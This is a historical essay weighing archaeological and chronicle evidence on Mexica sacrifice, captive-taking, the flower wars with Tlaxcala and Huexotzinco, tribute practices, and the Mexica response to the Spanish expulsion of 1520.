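Between 1948 and 2011, archaeologists found the remains of only 142 victims under Mexico City. The number rose sharply after 2015, when a team from INAH, Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History, discovered part of the great tzompantli beneath a building near the Templo Mayor. The team also found a round tower of skulls, nearly five metres across according to Mexico News Daily's *Another 119 skulls discovered in Aztec skull tower in Tenochtitlán*. Martin used a count of 445 skulls in 2022. By May 2026 the team had recovered about 11,000 fragments from 665 people, according to ovr.news' *Mexico City's Huei Tzompantli Housed Skulls* (2026), which summarises a report in the newspaper *La Jornada*.

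The tower supports part of Tapia's account. He had written that a tower of skulls and mortar stood at each end of the rack, but some scholars had come to doubt that the rack existed, according to UNAM Global. He evidently described the place well, even if he could not count the skulls accurately.

The remains are too incomplete to show that the Mexica sacrificed hundreds of people and not tens of thousands, though Martin takes their small number as a strong sign of this. The Spaniards tore down the temple and the rack and built a city on top of them. Only the north-east end of the rack's platform is visible, according to INAH's *Huei Tzompantli*. Captors and their helpers took away parts of the bodies, and nobody knows how many skulls the priests later reused or threw out. The 665 skulls are therefore a minimum for the number of people who died, and they cannot be used to work out a yearly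 rate because the Mexica built the tower in five stages. The better reasons to reject the figure of 80,400 are the practical difficulties of killing so many people so quickly, feeding the prisoners and disposing of the dead.

Victims found in a single deposit may have been killed at different times. Archaeologists found the remains of 42 children aged two to seven inside the platform of the Templo Mayor, in a deposit dedicated to the rain god Tlaloc. Leonardo López Luján, who directs the Templo Mayor Project, linked them to the great drought of 1454. But Chávez Balderas notes that the deposit dates from 1469 to 1481, and that Gregory Pereira thinks priests reopened the stone box and added bodies over time.

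### Who the victims were

Bones are better evidence of what kinds of people the priests killed. INAH's specialists have examined 214 skulls from the tower and identified 46.3 per cent as male and 37.4 per cent as female (INAH, *A 10 años del hallazgo del Huei Tzompantli de Tenochtitlan*, 2025). The rest are too incomplete to identify or belong to children. The share of women is much higher than at the Templo Mayor, where Martin puts it at about one in four.

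The archaeologist Lorena Vázquez Vallín has suggested that some of the women were fighters whom the Mexica captured in battle, according to El Economista's *Hallazgos en Huei Tzompantli revelan presencia de posibles mujeres guerreras* (2026). She points to the nearly equal numbers of men and women in a monument to the god of war, and to a similar pattern at Tlatelolco. This is possible, but equal numbers don't show what the women were doing before they were caught. Durán and Tezozomoc often describe Mexica soldiers taking women and children from defeated towns, so women on the rack could have been war captives without having fought. Others may have been slaves, since Chávez Balderas stresses that many victims came from the market.

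Oxygen isotopes can help distinguish newcomers from residents because the mix of isotopes in drinking water varies by region. Tooth enamel preserves the mix from childhood, while bone slowly takes on the mix of wherever a person lives later. *Residential patterns of Mexica human sacrifices at Mexico-Tenochtitlan and Mexico-Tlatelolco* (Moreiras Reynaga, Millaire and colleagues, 2021) analysed 36 victims from the Templo Mayor and 24 from a temple in Tlatelolco. It compared them with 24 people from Ecatepec, also in the valley, who had not been sacrificed.

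The Tlatelolco victims were almost all locals or long-term residents. The adults at the Templo Mayor were more mixed. Martin estimates that about half had lived in the valley for more than ten years, perhaps as slaves, while others had arrived shortly before they died. Some of the outsiders came from the Gulf coast, the west and the south-east, according to INAH's *Buscan decodificar las historias de los sacrificados* (2026). Moreiras Reynaga, in *The Life Histories of Aztec Sacrifices*, adds that their likely homes match well with the regions the Mexica conquered in particular reigns. Imperial expansion evidently brought victims to the temple, whether as prisoners, slaves or tribute.

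Martin reasons that the Mexica probably sacrificed captured warriors soon after taking them, so the long-term residents must have been slaves. This is likely for many of them, but the method can miss captives taken nearby. A warrior from Chalco, at the southern end of the valley, would have drunk much the same water as his captors. Some residents may also have come as children, whom Mexica armies sometimes seized in large numbers. López Luján, quoted by INAH, said that some people from the Templo Mayor collections arrived in Tenochtitlan in childhood. The sample is also biased because it comes from buried offerings, and priests may have chosen those victims differently from the men whose skulls went on the rack. New isotope tests on teeth from 83 of the tower skulls should show where those people were born.

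### From 600 victims to one soldier in forty

By a rough calculation, priests may have needed about 200 prisoners of war a year, which an army of 8,000 could supply in one annual campaign if one soldier in forty brought home a captive. The calculation assumes that priests killed 600 people a year, the top of Dodds Pennock's range for the calendar, and that a quarter were women, which leaves 450. No source gives a yearly number of children, but a guess of 50 leaves 400 men. If half of these men had lived in the valley for years, the other 200 were outsiders who could have been recent prisoners of war.

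The result depends mostly on the first number. This table keeps the same proportions and also shows the result for an army of 24,000, Durán's figure for one large campaign.

| Victims a year | Possible male war captives | Captives per soldier, army of 8,000 | Captives per soldier, army of 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 240 |
| 600 | 200 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 120 |
| 2,500 | about 830 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 29 |
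| 20,000 | about 6,700 | 5 in 6 | more than 1 in 4 |

Some of the subtractions may be too large. If the women were also spoils of war, the army had to bring back 275 people instead of 200, or one for every 29 soldiers, which doesn't change the conclusion much. If the state needed a few hundred victims a year, Martin is right that ordinary battles could have supplied them. A small army would have had to try harder to capture 2,500. Taking 20,000 would have dominated every campaign, but few historians now defend that figure for a normal year.

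Martin then uses the low need for victims as evidence that capture did not affect how warriors fought. This argument fails because warriors wanted captives to gain rank, and would have wanted them just as much if the temples already had enough victims. Even if only one warrior in forty took a captive, the other thirty-nine may have tried.

The system of ranks did not require an enormous number of prisoners either. Cervera Obregón estimates that Tenochtitlan could field about 20,000 men. If a tenth of them took the four captives needed for a jaguar suit over twenty-year careers, they would have brought back 400 a year. This is only an illustration, and youths who shared a captive would lower the total, but it shows that a few hundred captives a year could sustain a strong incentive to take them. The number of sacrifices is therefore good evidence of what the state had to plan for, but it doesn't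 reliably show what a man tried to do when he got close to an enemy.

### Killing in the campaigns of 1428 to 1519

Mexica armies may also have killed many more enemies than they captured. To check this, Isaac surveyed the chronicles reign by reign in his 1983 article "Aztec Warfare: Goals and Battlefield Comportment", leaving the flower wars for a separate study. His survey starts with the overthrow of the Tepanecs, when the victors destroyed Azcapotzalco, and describes slaughter in nearly every reign until the Spaniards arrived.

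In the war against Chalco, one of their longest, the Mexica killed many enemies even though they had a religious reason to take captives. Chimalpahin, a historian who wrote from Chalco's point of view, dated the war from 1446 to 1465. Moctezuma I had vowed to dedicate a new temple with Chalca blood, so before one of the early battles his soldiers received orders to take prisoners alive. According to Durán, there was still "not a man or boy" in the army who did not kill or capture someone, and many Chalca warriors died. In a later battle the Mexica broke the enemy army, killed everyone they caught in the pursuit and sacked the capital. Some 16,000 people fled to Huexotzinco.

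The bloodiest defeat came in 1478, when the Triple Alliance attacked Michoacan, the kingdom of the Purépecha to the west. Tezozomoc wrote that only 400 of 32,200 men escaped, and Durán wrote that 3,100 of 24,000 returned. Isaac argues from their wording that the missing men died on the battlefield and not later as sacrifices. This counts against Vaillant's idea that Mesoamerican battles cost few lives apart from prisoners. It is weaker evidence about Mexica warriors' preferences, since the Purépecha did most of the killing. Still, Mexica commanders had experience of an enemy destroying their army four decades before Cortés landed.

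Later kings sometimes ordered massacres. During a campaign on the Gulf slopes, Ahuitzotl's commanders told their men to take no prisoners, and when the enemy asked for peace, the soldiers killed the captives they already had. At Oztoman in Guerrero, according to Tezozomoc, the orders were to spare half the men for sacrifice in Tenochtitlan and kill everyone else. In Durán's version, the army killed all but the children and distributed 40,200 boys and girls among the cities of the valley. Both say the Mexica sent settlers to the emptied town.

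Moctezuma II also used killing to prevent future trouble. In one campaign in Oaxaca he ordered the deaths of everyone over fifty, because he thought older people encouraged rebellion. Against Tlachquiauco, which had stolen tribute on its way to Tenochtitlan, the army had orders to kill half of the fighting men, capture the other half, and leave the women, children and old people in the city. Isaac counts this among his examples of heavy killing, but it was equally an order to take a very large number of captives, and the ruler seems to have wanted both.

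Isaac also reports a clear counter-example, Axayacatl's inaugural war against Matlatzinco, west of the valley. Axayacatl wanted its people taken alive so that he could redden his temple with their blood, and Tezozomoc gives the order as "not to kill many". Isaac calls this one of very few battles he knows in which the stated aim was to limit killing. But the war also had a strategic purpose, since the king's adviser Tlacaelel feared that Matlatzinco would join Michoacan. Mass capture could serve that purpose well because, as Frances Berdan had observed, a province loses its soldiers whether they are killed in battle or sacrificed afterward.

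### How far one lost chronicle can be trusted

Most of Isaac's evidence goes back to the lost Crónica X, as he acknowledges, but some cases have other sources. Ixtlilxochitl, who wrote from Texcoco, agreed that the victors razed Azcapotzalco, and Chimalpahin is another source for Chalco. But Isaac's evidence for Michoacan, Metztitlan and Oztoman comes from the Crónica X writers, and for Tlachquiauco he has only Tezozomoc, as Durán does not mention that campaign.

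Tezozomoc also repeats details suspiciously often. Half the people die at Oztoman and at Tlachquiauco, and Moctezuma I's advisers recommend killing half the people in rebellious towns on the Gulf coast. In two campaigns in Oaxaca, the soldiers spare only children aged eight or younger. Lists of dead old men, old women, boys and girls recur often. These details look like conventional ways to describe a great victory. Some of his figures are also hard to believe, such as an army of 200,000 soldiers with 100,000 porters.

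None of these numbers should be relied on. The general picture is safer, because the writers had no obvious reason to invent the disaster in Michoacan, and sources from defeated Chalco and from Texcoco support the claim that these wars were long and destructive. Also, if the tradition from Tenochtitlan had been meant to present war mainly as a search for sacred victims, it would probably not have included so many boasts about leaving corpses.

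### Soldiers' aims and rulers' aims

Isaac wrote that the ordinary soldier "doubtless" saw war mainly as a chance to take prisoners, since this was almost the only way for a commoner to rise into the nobility. Loot was another attraction. He thought rulers and generals cared mainly about conquest, land and tribute, and usually saw sacrificial victims as secondary or even incidental. Martin cites Isaac's evidence of bloody battles to support his own position, but Isaac accepts much of what Martin denies about individual warriors.

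The orders support Isaac's distinction. A commander has little reason to forbid taking prisoners unless he expects his men to do it, so the command on the Gulf slopes suggests that soldiers were normally tempted to take captives but could refrain when told to. Isaac's claim that captives were incidental to rulers fits less well with Chalco, Matlatzinco and Tlachquiauco, where the orders explicitly called for them. "Secondary" fits these cases better, with exceptions when a king had a temple to dedicate or a coronation to celebrate.

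The failed campaign against Metztitlan in 1481 is the most revealing case. King Tizoc's army probably still lacked the veterans lost in Michoacan, and it was full of frightened young men. His generals sent a few experienced warriors among them, and the youths recovered enough to take forty prisoners. The generals, who had lost 300 men, then announced that they had "achieved the objective" and withdrew. Isaac treats the forty captives as an excuse for a defeat, and few people at home seem to have accepted it, since the army returned in disgrace. Yet the generals must have thought it at least plausible. According to the Codex Ramírez, inaugural wars were originally fought to bring back captives for sacrifice, so the generals were appealing to a standard that their listeners recognised, even though meeting it was no longer enough to make a king's war a success.

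Commanders also had trouble with soldiers who wanted loot. After the defeat of Xochimilco around 1430, the men complained that they had not been allowed to sack the city, and their leaders gave each of them a plot of land instead. About eighty years later, after the Mexica stormed Tototepec in Oaxaca, many soldiers went off to rob the neighbouring villages. According to Durán, getting the army back together took the whole day.

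## The flower wars

Vaillant and Soustelle held the traditional view that Nahua states arranged flower wars in advance so that both sides could take captives for their gods, while killing as few men as they could. This view shaped their picture of Mexica warfare in general. The evidence is thin and much of it comes from the Mexica side, so historians disagree even about which wars were flower wars.

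### Flower wars, conquests and coronation campaigns

Chimalpahin, the historian from Chalco, contrasted flower war (*xochiyaoyotl*) with *cocoltic yaoyotl*, or "angry war". Frederic Hicks, in *"Flowery War" in Aztec History* (1979), looked for every war that the early writers called flowery and found only three series of them, plus one battle with no details. He concluded that a flower war was any war not aimed at conquest. This definition is useful, but if the Mexica really wanted to conquer Tlaxcala, it excludes their most famous flower wars.

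An ordinary war of conquest ended when the losing city offered tribute. In Durán's account, quoted in Søren Pedersen's Aalborg University thesis *Xochiyaoyotl*, Moctezuma II distinguished such wars from flower wars when two Mixtec towns challenged him to war. He replied that fighting Huexotzinco was exercise for his soldiers, whereas the Mixtecs wanted to make the Mexica their vassals.

A coronation campaign was a new ruler's first war. Sahagún says its purpose was to conquer a province and take captives, which fits the actual campaigns better than the Codex Ramírez's mention of captives alone. In the Codex Ramírez's own account, Moctezuma II's army subdued a province, took captives and plunder, and punished people harshly enough to discourage other rebels. Martin sees these campaigns as a display of the new ruler's authority and notes that the captives included women and children.

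The origin of the coronation campaign is uncertain. Isaac notes that the Codex Ramírez credits Moctezuma I with starting the custom by attacking Chalco, while Durán and Tezozomoc describe an attack on Texcoco early in his reign. Texcoco gave in after slight resistance and ceded land to Mexica nobles. In either case, a coronation campaign was a war against a city or province that had not agreed to fight, even though the captives had a part in the ceremonies afterwards.

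### How armies met and fought

Most modern descriptions of a flower war follow Hassig's *Aztec Warfare*, which Cervera Obregón considers indispensable but not definitive. In Pedersen's summary, the two states agreed on a day and met on ground they left empty between their territories and regarded as sacred. They burned a large pyre of paper and incense between the armies to start the battle. The armies were smaller than usual and consisted mostly of nobles, who fought hand to hand and used few or no missiles.

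Hassig thinks the warriors avoided missiles because they wanted to show individual skill, which an arrow shot into a crowd could not do. Pedersen thinks they avoided missiles because they wanted captives, and infers that they probably fought duels, though he admits that nobody knows exactly how the fighting went. Because his inference assumes that the battles were fought to take captives, the duels cannot be used as evidence that they were.

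Durán's accounts of particular battles are less orderly. Around 1503, Moctezuma II challenged Huexotzinco to meet him on the plain of Atlixco in three days. According to Durán, the Triple Alliance brought 100,000 men, but only two hundred from each side began the fight, and others joined as it went on. The battle ended in a rout of the Mexica and their allies. Three of Moctezuma's brothers died, including Tlacahuepan.

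A few years later the people of Cholula invited the Mexica to a skirmish, which they said would please the gods. The fighting lasted all day, and the Triple Alliance lost 8,200 men. The next morning the Cholulans announced that they had had enough practice and recreation, and wished the Mexica a peaceful journey home. Durán's figures may be far too high, but if they are even roughly right, the battle was as deadly as many wars of conquest, despite the courtesies.

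### From Chalco to Tlaxcala

The earliest war that Chimalpahin called flowery took place in 1324 and involved no Mexica. As Hicks retells it, a mock battle at a temple ceremony in Chalco got out of hand and some of the participants died. For eight years afterwards, the Chalca harassed the Tlacochcalca, one of their own groups. They threw burning sticks at Tlacochcalca children and put chilli in the group's drinking water.

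In 1376 the Mexica and the Chalca began a more formal series of battles. Nobles on each side released the nobles they captured, and "only some of the commoners got killed". The Annals of Cuauhtitlan compare this war to a game. The conflict later became an angry war, and both sides began to sacrifice their noble captives.

The sources disagree about when this happened. Chimalpahin variously says the flower war lasted eight, twelve or forty years, and the Annals date the real war to 1385. Dodds Pennock puts the change after 1415 and holds that the flower wars continued but now supplied noble victims for sacrifice. Hicks thinks the sacrifices show that the flower war had ended. Chimalpahin wrote that anger had "destroyed" the flower war, which favours Hicks's reading. Even if Hicks is right, a limited contest could become deadly without either side being conquered.

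This history also makes it unlikely that the Mexica invented the practice. Laura Alicino argues in *El concepto de xochiyaoyotl en el mundo prehispánico* (2019) that they took over an existing idea and adapted it to their empire's political needs.

The best-known flower wars began in the 1450s between the Triple Alliance and the states across the mountains to the east. Tezozomoc sometimes called these wars flowery, but the Tlaxcalans did not. Isaac's *The Aztec "Flowery War"* (1983) reconstructs the later stages. The dates are approximate.

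- 1503: Huexotzinco defeats the Triple Alliance at Atlixco.
- 1506: The Triple Alliance fights Huexotzinco, Tlaxcala and Cholula, with heavy losses on both sides.
- 1507 to 1512: Tlaxcala turns on Huexotzinco, seizes land and burns its maize.
- 1512: Starving Huexotzincans take refuge in Tenochtitlan. Their state joins the Triple Alliance, and together they attack Tlaxcala.
- 1516: Huexotzinco leaves the alliance and goes back to its old partners.
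- 1517: Tlaxcala and Huexotzinco rout the Triple Alliance.
- 1518: Tlaxcala subdues Huexotzinco, while Cholula leans towards the Mexica.

Any explanation of the flower wars has to fit these events. It also helps to ask separately why the wars began, why the two sides sometimes arranged their battles, and why Tlaxcala was still independent in 1519, because many of the rival theories explain one of these better than the others.

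### A supply of victims

Durán and Tezozomoc trace the flower wars to Moctezuma I's adviser Tlacaelel. Moctezuma wanted to dedicate a new temple with prisoners from Oaxaca, but the building was unfinished, and he worried that there might be no captives left when it was ready. In Durán's version, Tlacaelel proposed to treat Tlaxcala, Huexotzinco and four other places as a market where the army could buy victims with its own blood. These places were close enough for captives to arrive fresh, and the Mexica were not to destroy them, so that the army could keep returning for more.

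León-Portilla made these wars central to his theory of Tlacaelel's reforms. But in Tezozomoc's version of the same speech, Tlacaelel wants "cruel war" to make the eastern states into vassals, and he expects tribute, trade goods and slaves as well as victims. The historian Susan Schroeder, whom Martin cites, finds that Indigenous sources generally give Tlacaelel political and economic motives.

Ixtlilxochitl tells another story, in which the famine of 1454 led the priests to demand regular sacrifices. A Tlaxcalan lord then proposed a treaty under which a battle would be held every twenty days, with Tlaxcala, Huexotzinco and Cholula taking turns, and neither side would seize land. Isaac finds no sign of this timetable in accounts of the battles, and only writers from Texcoco mention the treaty. They had a reason to favor the story, because Tlaxcala and Huexotzinco had sheltered Texcoco's king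 when he was a young fugitive, and a treaty would excuse Texcoco for later attacking them. A Tlaxcalan lord is also unlikely to have invited a much stronger power to make war on his people.

Isaac's main test of the theory is the admission of Huexotzinco as an ally in 1512. If the Mexica had kept it independent as a source of victims, it is hard to see why they would ally with it while they still believed their gods needed blood. This is a strong objection to the claim that the Mexica deliberately preserved these states, but a weaker one to the claim that they valued the captives, since they could still take captives from Tlaxcala.

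Another problem is how many men the Triple Alliance lost in taking captives. Tezozomoc reports that in the fighting around 1506 it captured 1,200 enemies and lost 18,200 men, or about fifteen men for every captive. The exact numbers cannot be trusted, but a chronicler who thought of these battles as a convenient market for captives would have had little reason to invent such heavy losses.

### Training young warriors

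When Andrés de Tapia asked Moctezuma II why the Mexica had not finished off the Tlaxcalans, Moctezuma replied that the Mexica needed somewhere nearby to train their young men and wanted people to sacrifice. Hicks complains that modern writers remember only the sacrifices. By 1590 José de Acosta was already calling sacrifice the main reason, though Tapia had not reported Moctezuma saying so.

Training explains the early battles with Chalco well, since they apparently produced no sacrificial victims. The empire lived on tribute and needed experienced soldiers, as the fear among its recruits at Metztitlan had shown. Dodds Pennock objects that the ablest warriors seem to have fought in the flower wars. This counts against the idea that the wars were meant to teach novices, but experienced nobles may also have wanted practice.

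The later wars are much harder to explain as practice. According to Durán, the Triple Alliance fought Tlaxcala for twenty days in 1512 and had to call up emergency reinforcements. After the defeat of 1517, Moctezuma was so angry that he stripped his officers of their insignia and privileges, which would be an odd response to losing a practice battle. The Mexica were also fighting full-scale wars elsewhere almost constantly, so their soldiers already had plenty of experience.

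### An excuse for failing to conquer Tlaxcala

Isaac thinks the Mexica left these states independent because they could not conquer them. For most of the period they faced Huexotzinco, Tlaxcala and Cholula together. Mountains protected the valley, and Tlaxcala had forts on its borders, where it also settled refugees from Mexica wars and required them to stay armed. The Mexica were also busy with revolts and other dangerous enemies, so they could never concentrate on the east for long. The Tlaxcalans told Cortés that reluctant soldiers in the Mexica army warned them of attacks.

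The empire had good reasons to want the valley, which had farmland and large markets and took in the empire's political refugees. Berdan doubts that Tlaxcala's tribute would have been worth much compared with the luxuries of distant provinces. Isaac replies, using Berdan's own research, that the capitals relied on nearby provinces for food, which Tlaxcala could have supplied.

On this view, Moctezuma's reply to Tapia was an excuse, because he could hardly tell a foreign officer that his own army had failed to conquer Tlaxcala for sixty years. Diego Muñoz Camargo, the main historian of Tlaxcala, knew the story that the Mexica kept his people "like quail in a cage" and rejected it. He pointed to the hatred between the two peoples, who never intermarried, although people in the other provinces did. Muñoz Camargo had reasons to present Tlaxcala as unconquerable. But the Mexica defeats of 1503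 and 1517 also appear in Durán, whose history favours the Mexica, and they make Isaac's explanation of Tlaxcala's survival the most convincing.

It explains less about the challenges, appointed days and exchanges of gifts. Isaac suggests that the gifts and visits marked truces, during which the Mexica could replace their losses and their enemies could consider surrender. This is plausible, but it does not explain why armies sometimes agreed to meet on a particular field.

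### Wearing down a smaller enemy

In Hassig's theory, when an enemy was too strong to conquer at once, the Mexica could wear it down in limited, arranged battles while they took the land around it. Martin attributes this theory to both Hassig and Isaac, although Isaac mainly argues that the Mexica tried to conquer the valley and failed.

Hassig's key point is that equal losses hurt the smaller state more if both sides bring the same fixed number of men. Suppose one state has 50,000 warriors and the other 10,000. Each sends 1,000 men and loses 200. Neither has won the battle, but the larger state has lost 0.4 per cent of its warriors and the smaller one 2 per cent. After twenty such battles they would have 46,000 and 6,000 men left, and the larger state's advantage would have grown from five to one to nearly eight to one.

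New recruits would widen the gap. If each state gains one young warrior a year for every hundred it already has, and they fight once a year, then in the first year the larger state gains 500 men and the smaller one gains 100, while each loses 200. The smaller state's rulers might still agree to fight with equal numbers, because they would then avoid facing the whole imperial army on one day.

The theory fits Huexotzinco well. Huexotzinco had long been the strongest state in the valley, but it became so weak that Tlaxcala could overrun its land and drive its people to Tenochtitlan for help. The idea of encirclement fits Tlaxcala, which had imperial provinces on three sides and was short of salt. But the battles after 1500 did not stay small or equal, and Tlaxcala drew recruits from the refugees on its borders, which the example leaves out. Tlaxcala also gained from Huexotzinco's decline before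 the Mexica did. None of the speeches that Isaac quotes from the chronicles proposes wearing an enemy down in this way, so Mexica rulers may not have seen the strategy as clearly as historians do.

### Display and religious duty

Martin also discusses Isabel Bueno Bravo, who thinks the real aim of the flower wars was to show off Mexica power and frighten other cities into surrendering without a costly war. The Mexica certainly put on displays for their enemies. Rulers of Tlaxcala and Huexotzinco secretly attended ceremonies in Tenochtitlan, where they saw the city's wealth and the sacrifice of many captives.

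The later flower wars, however, failed to intimidate people. Huexotzinco asked for protection because Tlaxcala was starving it. If other states judged Mexica strength by these battles, they could also see weakness in them. After the defeat at Atlixco, the two Mixtec towns challenged Moctezuma, then closed the roads and attacked merchants.

Dodds Pennock considers the flower wars the most explicitly religious of Mexica wars. They supplied victims, and the combat itself honoured the gods. This reading explains the pyre, the sacred ground and the Cholulans' invitation better than a purely military theory. Warriors could believe these religious ideas while their rulers also wanted land.

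Pedersen agrees that religion was central, and argues that Moctezuma fought at Atlixco to get captives for the coming festival of Tlacaxipehualiztli. After the defeat, Moctezuma ordered a campaign against the Mixtec towns to get victims for the feast. According to Durán, priests sacrificed more than a thousand people from one of these towns at the feast. This is good evidence that Moctezuma wanted captives, but it also shows that he could get them from an ordinary war against rebels, so he did not need flower wars to do so.

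Religion and the wish to show skill probably explain much of how these battles were fought, and training may also have been a motive, especially early on. By 1500 the wars with Huexotzinco and Tlaxcala look more like a long struggle for power in which both sides still sometimes followed the old conventions.

### What they add to the capture argument

The flower wars show that Nahua states could limit a battle by agreement and that nobles valued such fighting. At most, they support the capture argument by suggesting that men who had practised this fighting for years may have brought its habits into other wars. But the limits held only if both sides kept them, and the war with Chalco shows that they could break down even between neighbours who shared them. The Mexica also had a separate word for angry war. Many of the warriors who faced the Spaniards in 1520 must have experienced that kind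 of war too, some of them in the defeat by Tlaxcala three years earlier.

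## Tribute, submission and how wars were expected to end

The Mexica expected a war of conquest to end when the losing city offered tribute. Clendinnen suggests that this expectation hurt them against Cortés, because they took the war to be over after they drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan in 1520. Someone who agrees with Martin that warriors did not fight for captives could still accept this explanation of why the Mexica let the Spaniards get away.

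### How a city became a tributary

As Clendinnen describes it, a campaign beyond the valley typically began when the Mexica asked a town to help with a project such as an aqueduct or a temple. A town that agreed accepted a lower rank. A town that felt strong enough to refuse might kill the envoys, then watch the roads and look for allies. If it lost the war that followed, the Mexica often burned its temple before its leaders agreed on the tribute they would pay. Historians usually add that the victors took the town's gods to Tenochtitlan, and that cities paid less tribute if they submitted without a fight.

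Surrender could even save people who were already prisoners. When Chiapan, far to the south, surrendered after a bloody battle, the commanders in Tezozomoc's account told their men to release the captives. But in Durán's version, the army tied up the priests and officials and set fire to the temple, which Isaac takes to mean that they died inside.

A defeated town then largely governed itself. Even when the Mexica killed its ruler, they usually let his dynasty continue, and its men went to later wars under their own leaders and banners. Clendinnen compares the empire to an acrobats' pyramid, where those at the top had to watch nervously for movement below. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, defends the arrangement as a sensible strategy but adds that it relied on subjects believing that nobody could beat the Mexica.

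The Mexica could also end a war by taking direct control of a city or resettling it. When they defeated their sister city, Tlatelolco, in 1473, they threw its ruler down the steps of his own temple, filled its shrines with rubbish and put it under a military governor. They emptied Oztoman and sent settlers there. Martin notes that they installed governors in restive cities such as Chalco, and that by the early sixteenth century their officials directly administered many Tepanec cities. Indirect rule was therefore a policy that rulers could drop when a place was close to home or especially troublesome.

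They had a practical reason to prefer it, since people who were killed could not pay tribute. The Codex Mendoza lists captives as a regular demand only for Tepeacac, which was close to Tlaxcala and could presumably capture people there. Clendinnen mentions that towns also handed over groups of their own captives for particular Mexica ceremonies. If these were occasional contributions, they would not appear in a list of regular tribute, and Durán could still be right that subject cities often sent captives.

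### Cuetlaxtla, defeated twice

Cuetlaxtla, near the Gulf coast, is an example of a city that submitted and later refused to pay tribute. Moctezuma I's army conquered it in the mid-fifteenth century. According to Tezozomoc, the soldiers killed people of all ages before they let the city surrender. The city later stopped paying, encouraged by Tlaxcala's promise of help. When Mexica envoys came to find out why, the people of Cuetlaxtla killed them, stuffed the bodies with straw, sat them in places of honour and pretended to pay them homage.

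In Tezozomoc's account, Moctezuma wanted to destroy the rebel towns on the coast, until his advisers talked him into killing only half the people and doubling the tribute for the rest. Martin follows Durán's milder account, in which the citizens, who had not supported the revolt, surrendered after a brief battle. The Mexica executed the rebellious lords, spared everyone else and raised the tribute. The new demands included live snakes and ocelots with white fur, which must have been extremely hard to find. Clendinnen thinks the point was psychological, because a man hunting for snakes in a cave would feel Moctezuma's power directly.

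Martin uses Cuetlaxtla to show that the Mexica would pass up captives for the sake of tribute. The case supports him, though less clearly if Tezozomoc is right about the killing. It also matters for 1520, because the Mexica expected a defeated town to pay tribute but knew from experience that it might find an ally and fight again. It is therefore hard to believe that their customs led them to assume a beaten enemy would stay beaten, especially one who had escaped to Tlaxcala without submitting or paying anything.

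### "Men without a city"

Clendinnen writes that the Spaniards, as "men without a city", could not be "bought, seduced, or terrified" into the Mexica system. They had no temple to burn, no fields or workshops from which to pay tribute, and no local lord whom the Mexica could leave in place and marry into their own family.

Moctezuma seems to have tried to impress the Spaniards. He sent Cortés a golden disk as big as a cartwheel and an even bigger silver one, and Cortés sent back three shirts and a cup. Clendinnen reads Moctezuma's gifts as a claim to superiority, since only a very great ruler could give so much away. She thinks he let the Spaniards into the city for the same reason, so that they would see how powerful he was. Cortés took the gifts as a sign of submission or as bribes. *Moctezuma Sends Gold to the Spaniards* (Fitch, 2004) excerpts a passage from his second letter in which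 six Mexica lords arrive while he is fighting the Tlaxcalans. They offer the Spanish king a yearly tribute of gold, silver, precious stones, slaves and cotton cloth, on condition that Cortés stays out of Moctezuma's lands.

Cortés had good reason to describe a gift as tribute, because tribute would make Moctezuma a subject of the king. But if the offer was roughly as he reports it, Moctezuma, who normally received tribute, was willing to pay it to make a dangerous stranger go away, which would have been a flexible response even though it failed.

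The idea of fighters without a city was also less foreign to the Mexica than Clendinnen's phrase suggests. By her own account, they had been such fighters themselves before they founded Tenochtitlan, when they wandered from place to place and for a time served the city of Culhuacan as mercenaries in return for its protection. The Tlaxcalans, too, found a place for the Spaniards without great difficulty, as allies with unusual weapons.

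Clendinnen's phrase is most useful as a description of where Spanish strength came from. In the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, Cortés says that after the expulsion he sent four ships to Hispaniola for horses and men, and arranged to buy four more to bring horses, crossbows and powder. The Mexica could destroy the force in front of them, but they could not reach the islands from which the next one would come. This disadvantage would have been just as serious for a people with different ideas about how wars end.

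### After the expulsion

Clendinnen claims that the new leaders of Tenochtitlan believed the Spanish threat was over after the expulsion of 1520, because the expulsion was so decisive and because of Mexica "rules of war". She doesn't say in that passage what the rules were.

The best support for her view is *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 27*, which James Lockhart translated from the Nahuatl. It reports that when the Spaniards had left, people thought "that they had gone forever". The Mexica swept out and redecorated their temples, and a few weeks later they held a great festival for all their gods. Their belief was reasonable, since by Ross Hassig's figures Cortés had lost more than 865 Spaniards and about 1,000 Tlaxcalans by the time he reached Tlaxcala.

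But the same chapter describes a pursuit. A large Mexica force caught up with the Spaniards near a mountain called Tonan and posted lookouts to see when they broke camp. When the Spaniards moved off, the lookouts shouted for everyone to follow. The Spaniards turned and charged, in what historians usually identify as the battle of Otumba, and killed a great many of the Mexica. Those who fought from a distance survived. The remaining army gave up the chase, burned its dead and buried the bones. The Mexica had tried to finish the Spaniards off and lost, which is a much simpler explanation of why the pursuit stopped than any rule of war.

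The Spanish text beside the Nahuatl adds that it was these returning warriors who said the Spaniards had fled and would never come back. The warriors had just been badly defeated, so they had an obvious motive for saying this. The generals at Metztitlan had similarly declared that forty captives were all they had come for.

Smallpox came too late to explain what happened in July. According to *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 29*, it began in the month of Tepeilhuitl, around October, just as the Mexica were preparing for another campaign.

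The change of ruler may have caused some delay. Moctezuma was dead, and a prisoner told Cortés that the heir had died at the bridges during the Spaniards' escape. Clendinnen cites a Tlatelolcan account of disarray among Tenochtitlan's ruling group at this time, but she also says the Mexica had replaced Moctezuma before he died, so they were probably not leaderless for long. The new ruler, Cuitláhuac, died of smallpox a few months later, and his death probably did more damage because he had already shown what he meant to do.

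In his letter of 30 October 1520, Cortés reported that Cuitláhuac was fortifying Tenochtitlan and other cities with walls, ditches and underground passages. Cuitláhuac's men were making long, heavy lances to use against horsemen, and Cortés's soldiers had already found some at Tepeacac and Huaquechula. There were Mexica garrisons at Huaquechula and Izúcar, south-east of the valley, and the one at Huaquechula had built barracks as large as three good-sized villages. Cortés also wrote that Cuitláhuac had sent messengers through the empire to offer his subjects a year without tribute or labour service if they made all-out war on the Christians and their Indigenous allies, killing them or driving them out of the country.

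Some of this came from prisoners, and Cortés was asking for reinforcements, so he had reason to make the danger sound serious. But he fought the garrisons himself, and his men had handled the lances. Even allowing for exaggeration, this is strong evidence against Clendinnen. Barracks, fortifications and a new weapon take time to make, so the leaders must have started work well before the end of October. If they ever thought the war was over, it was probably only for a few weeks.

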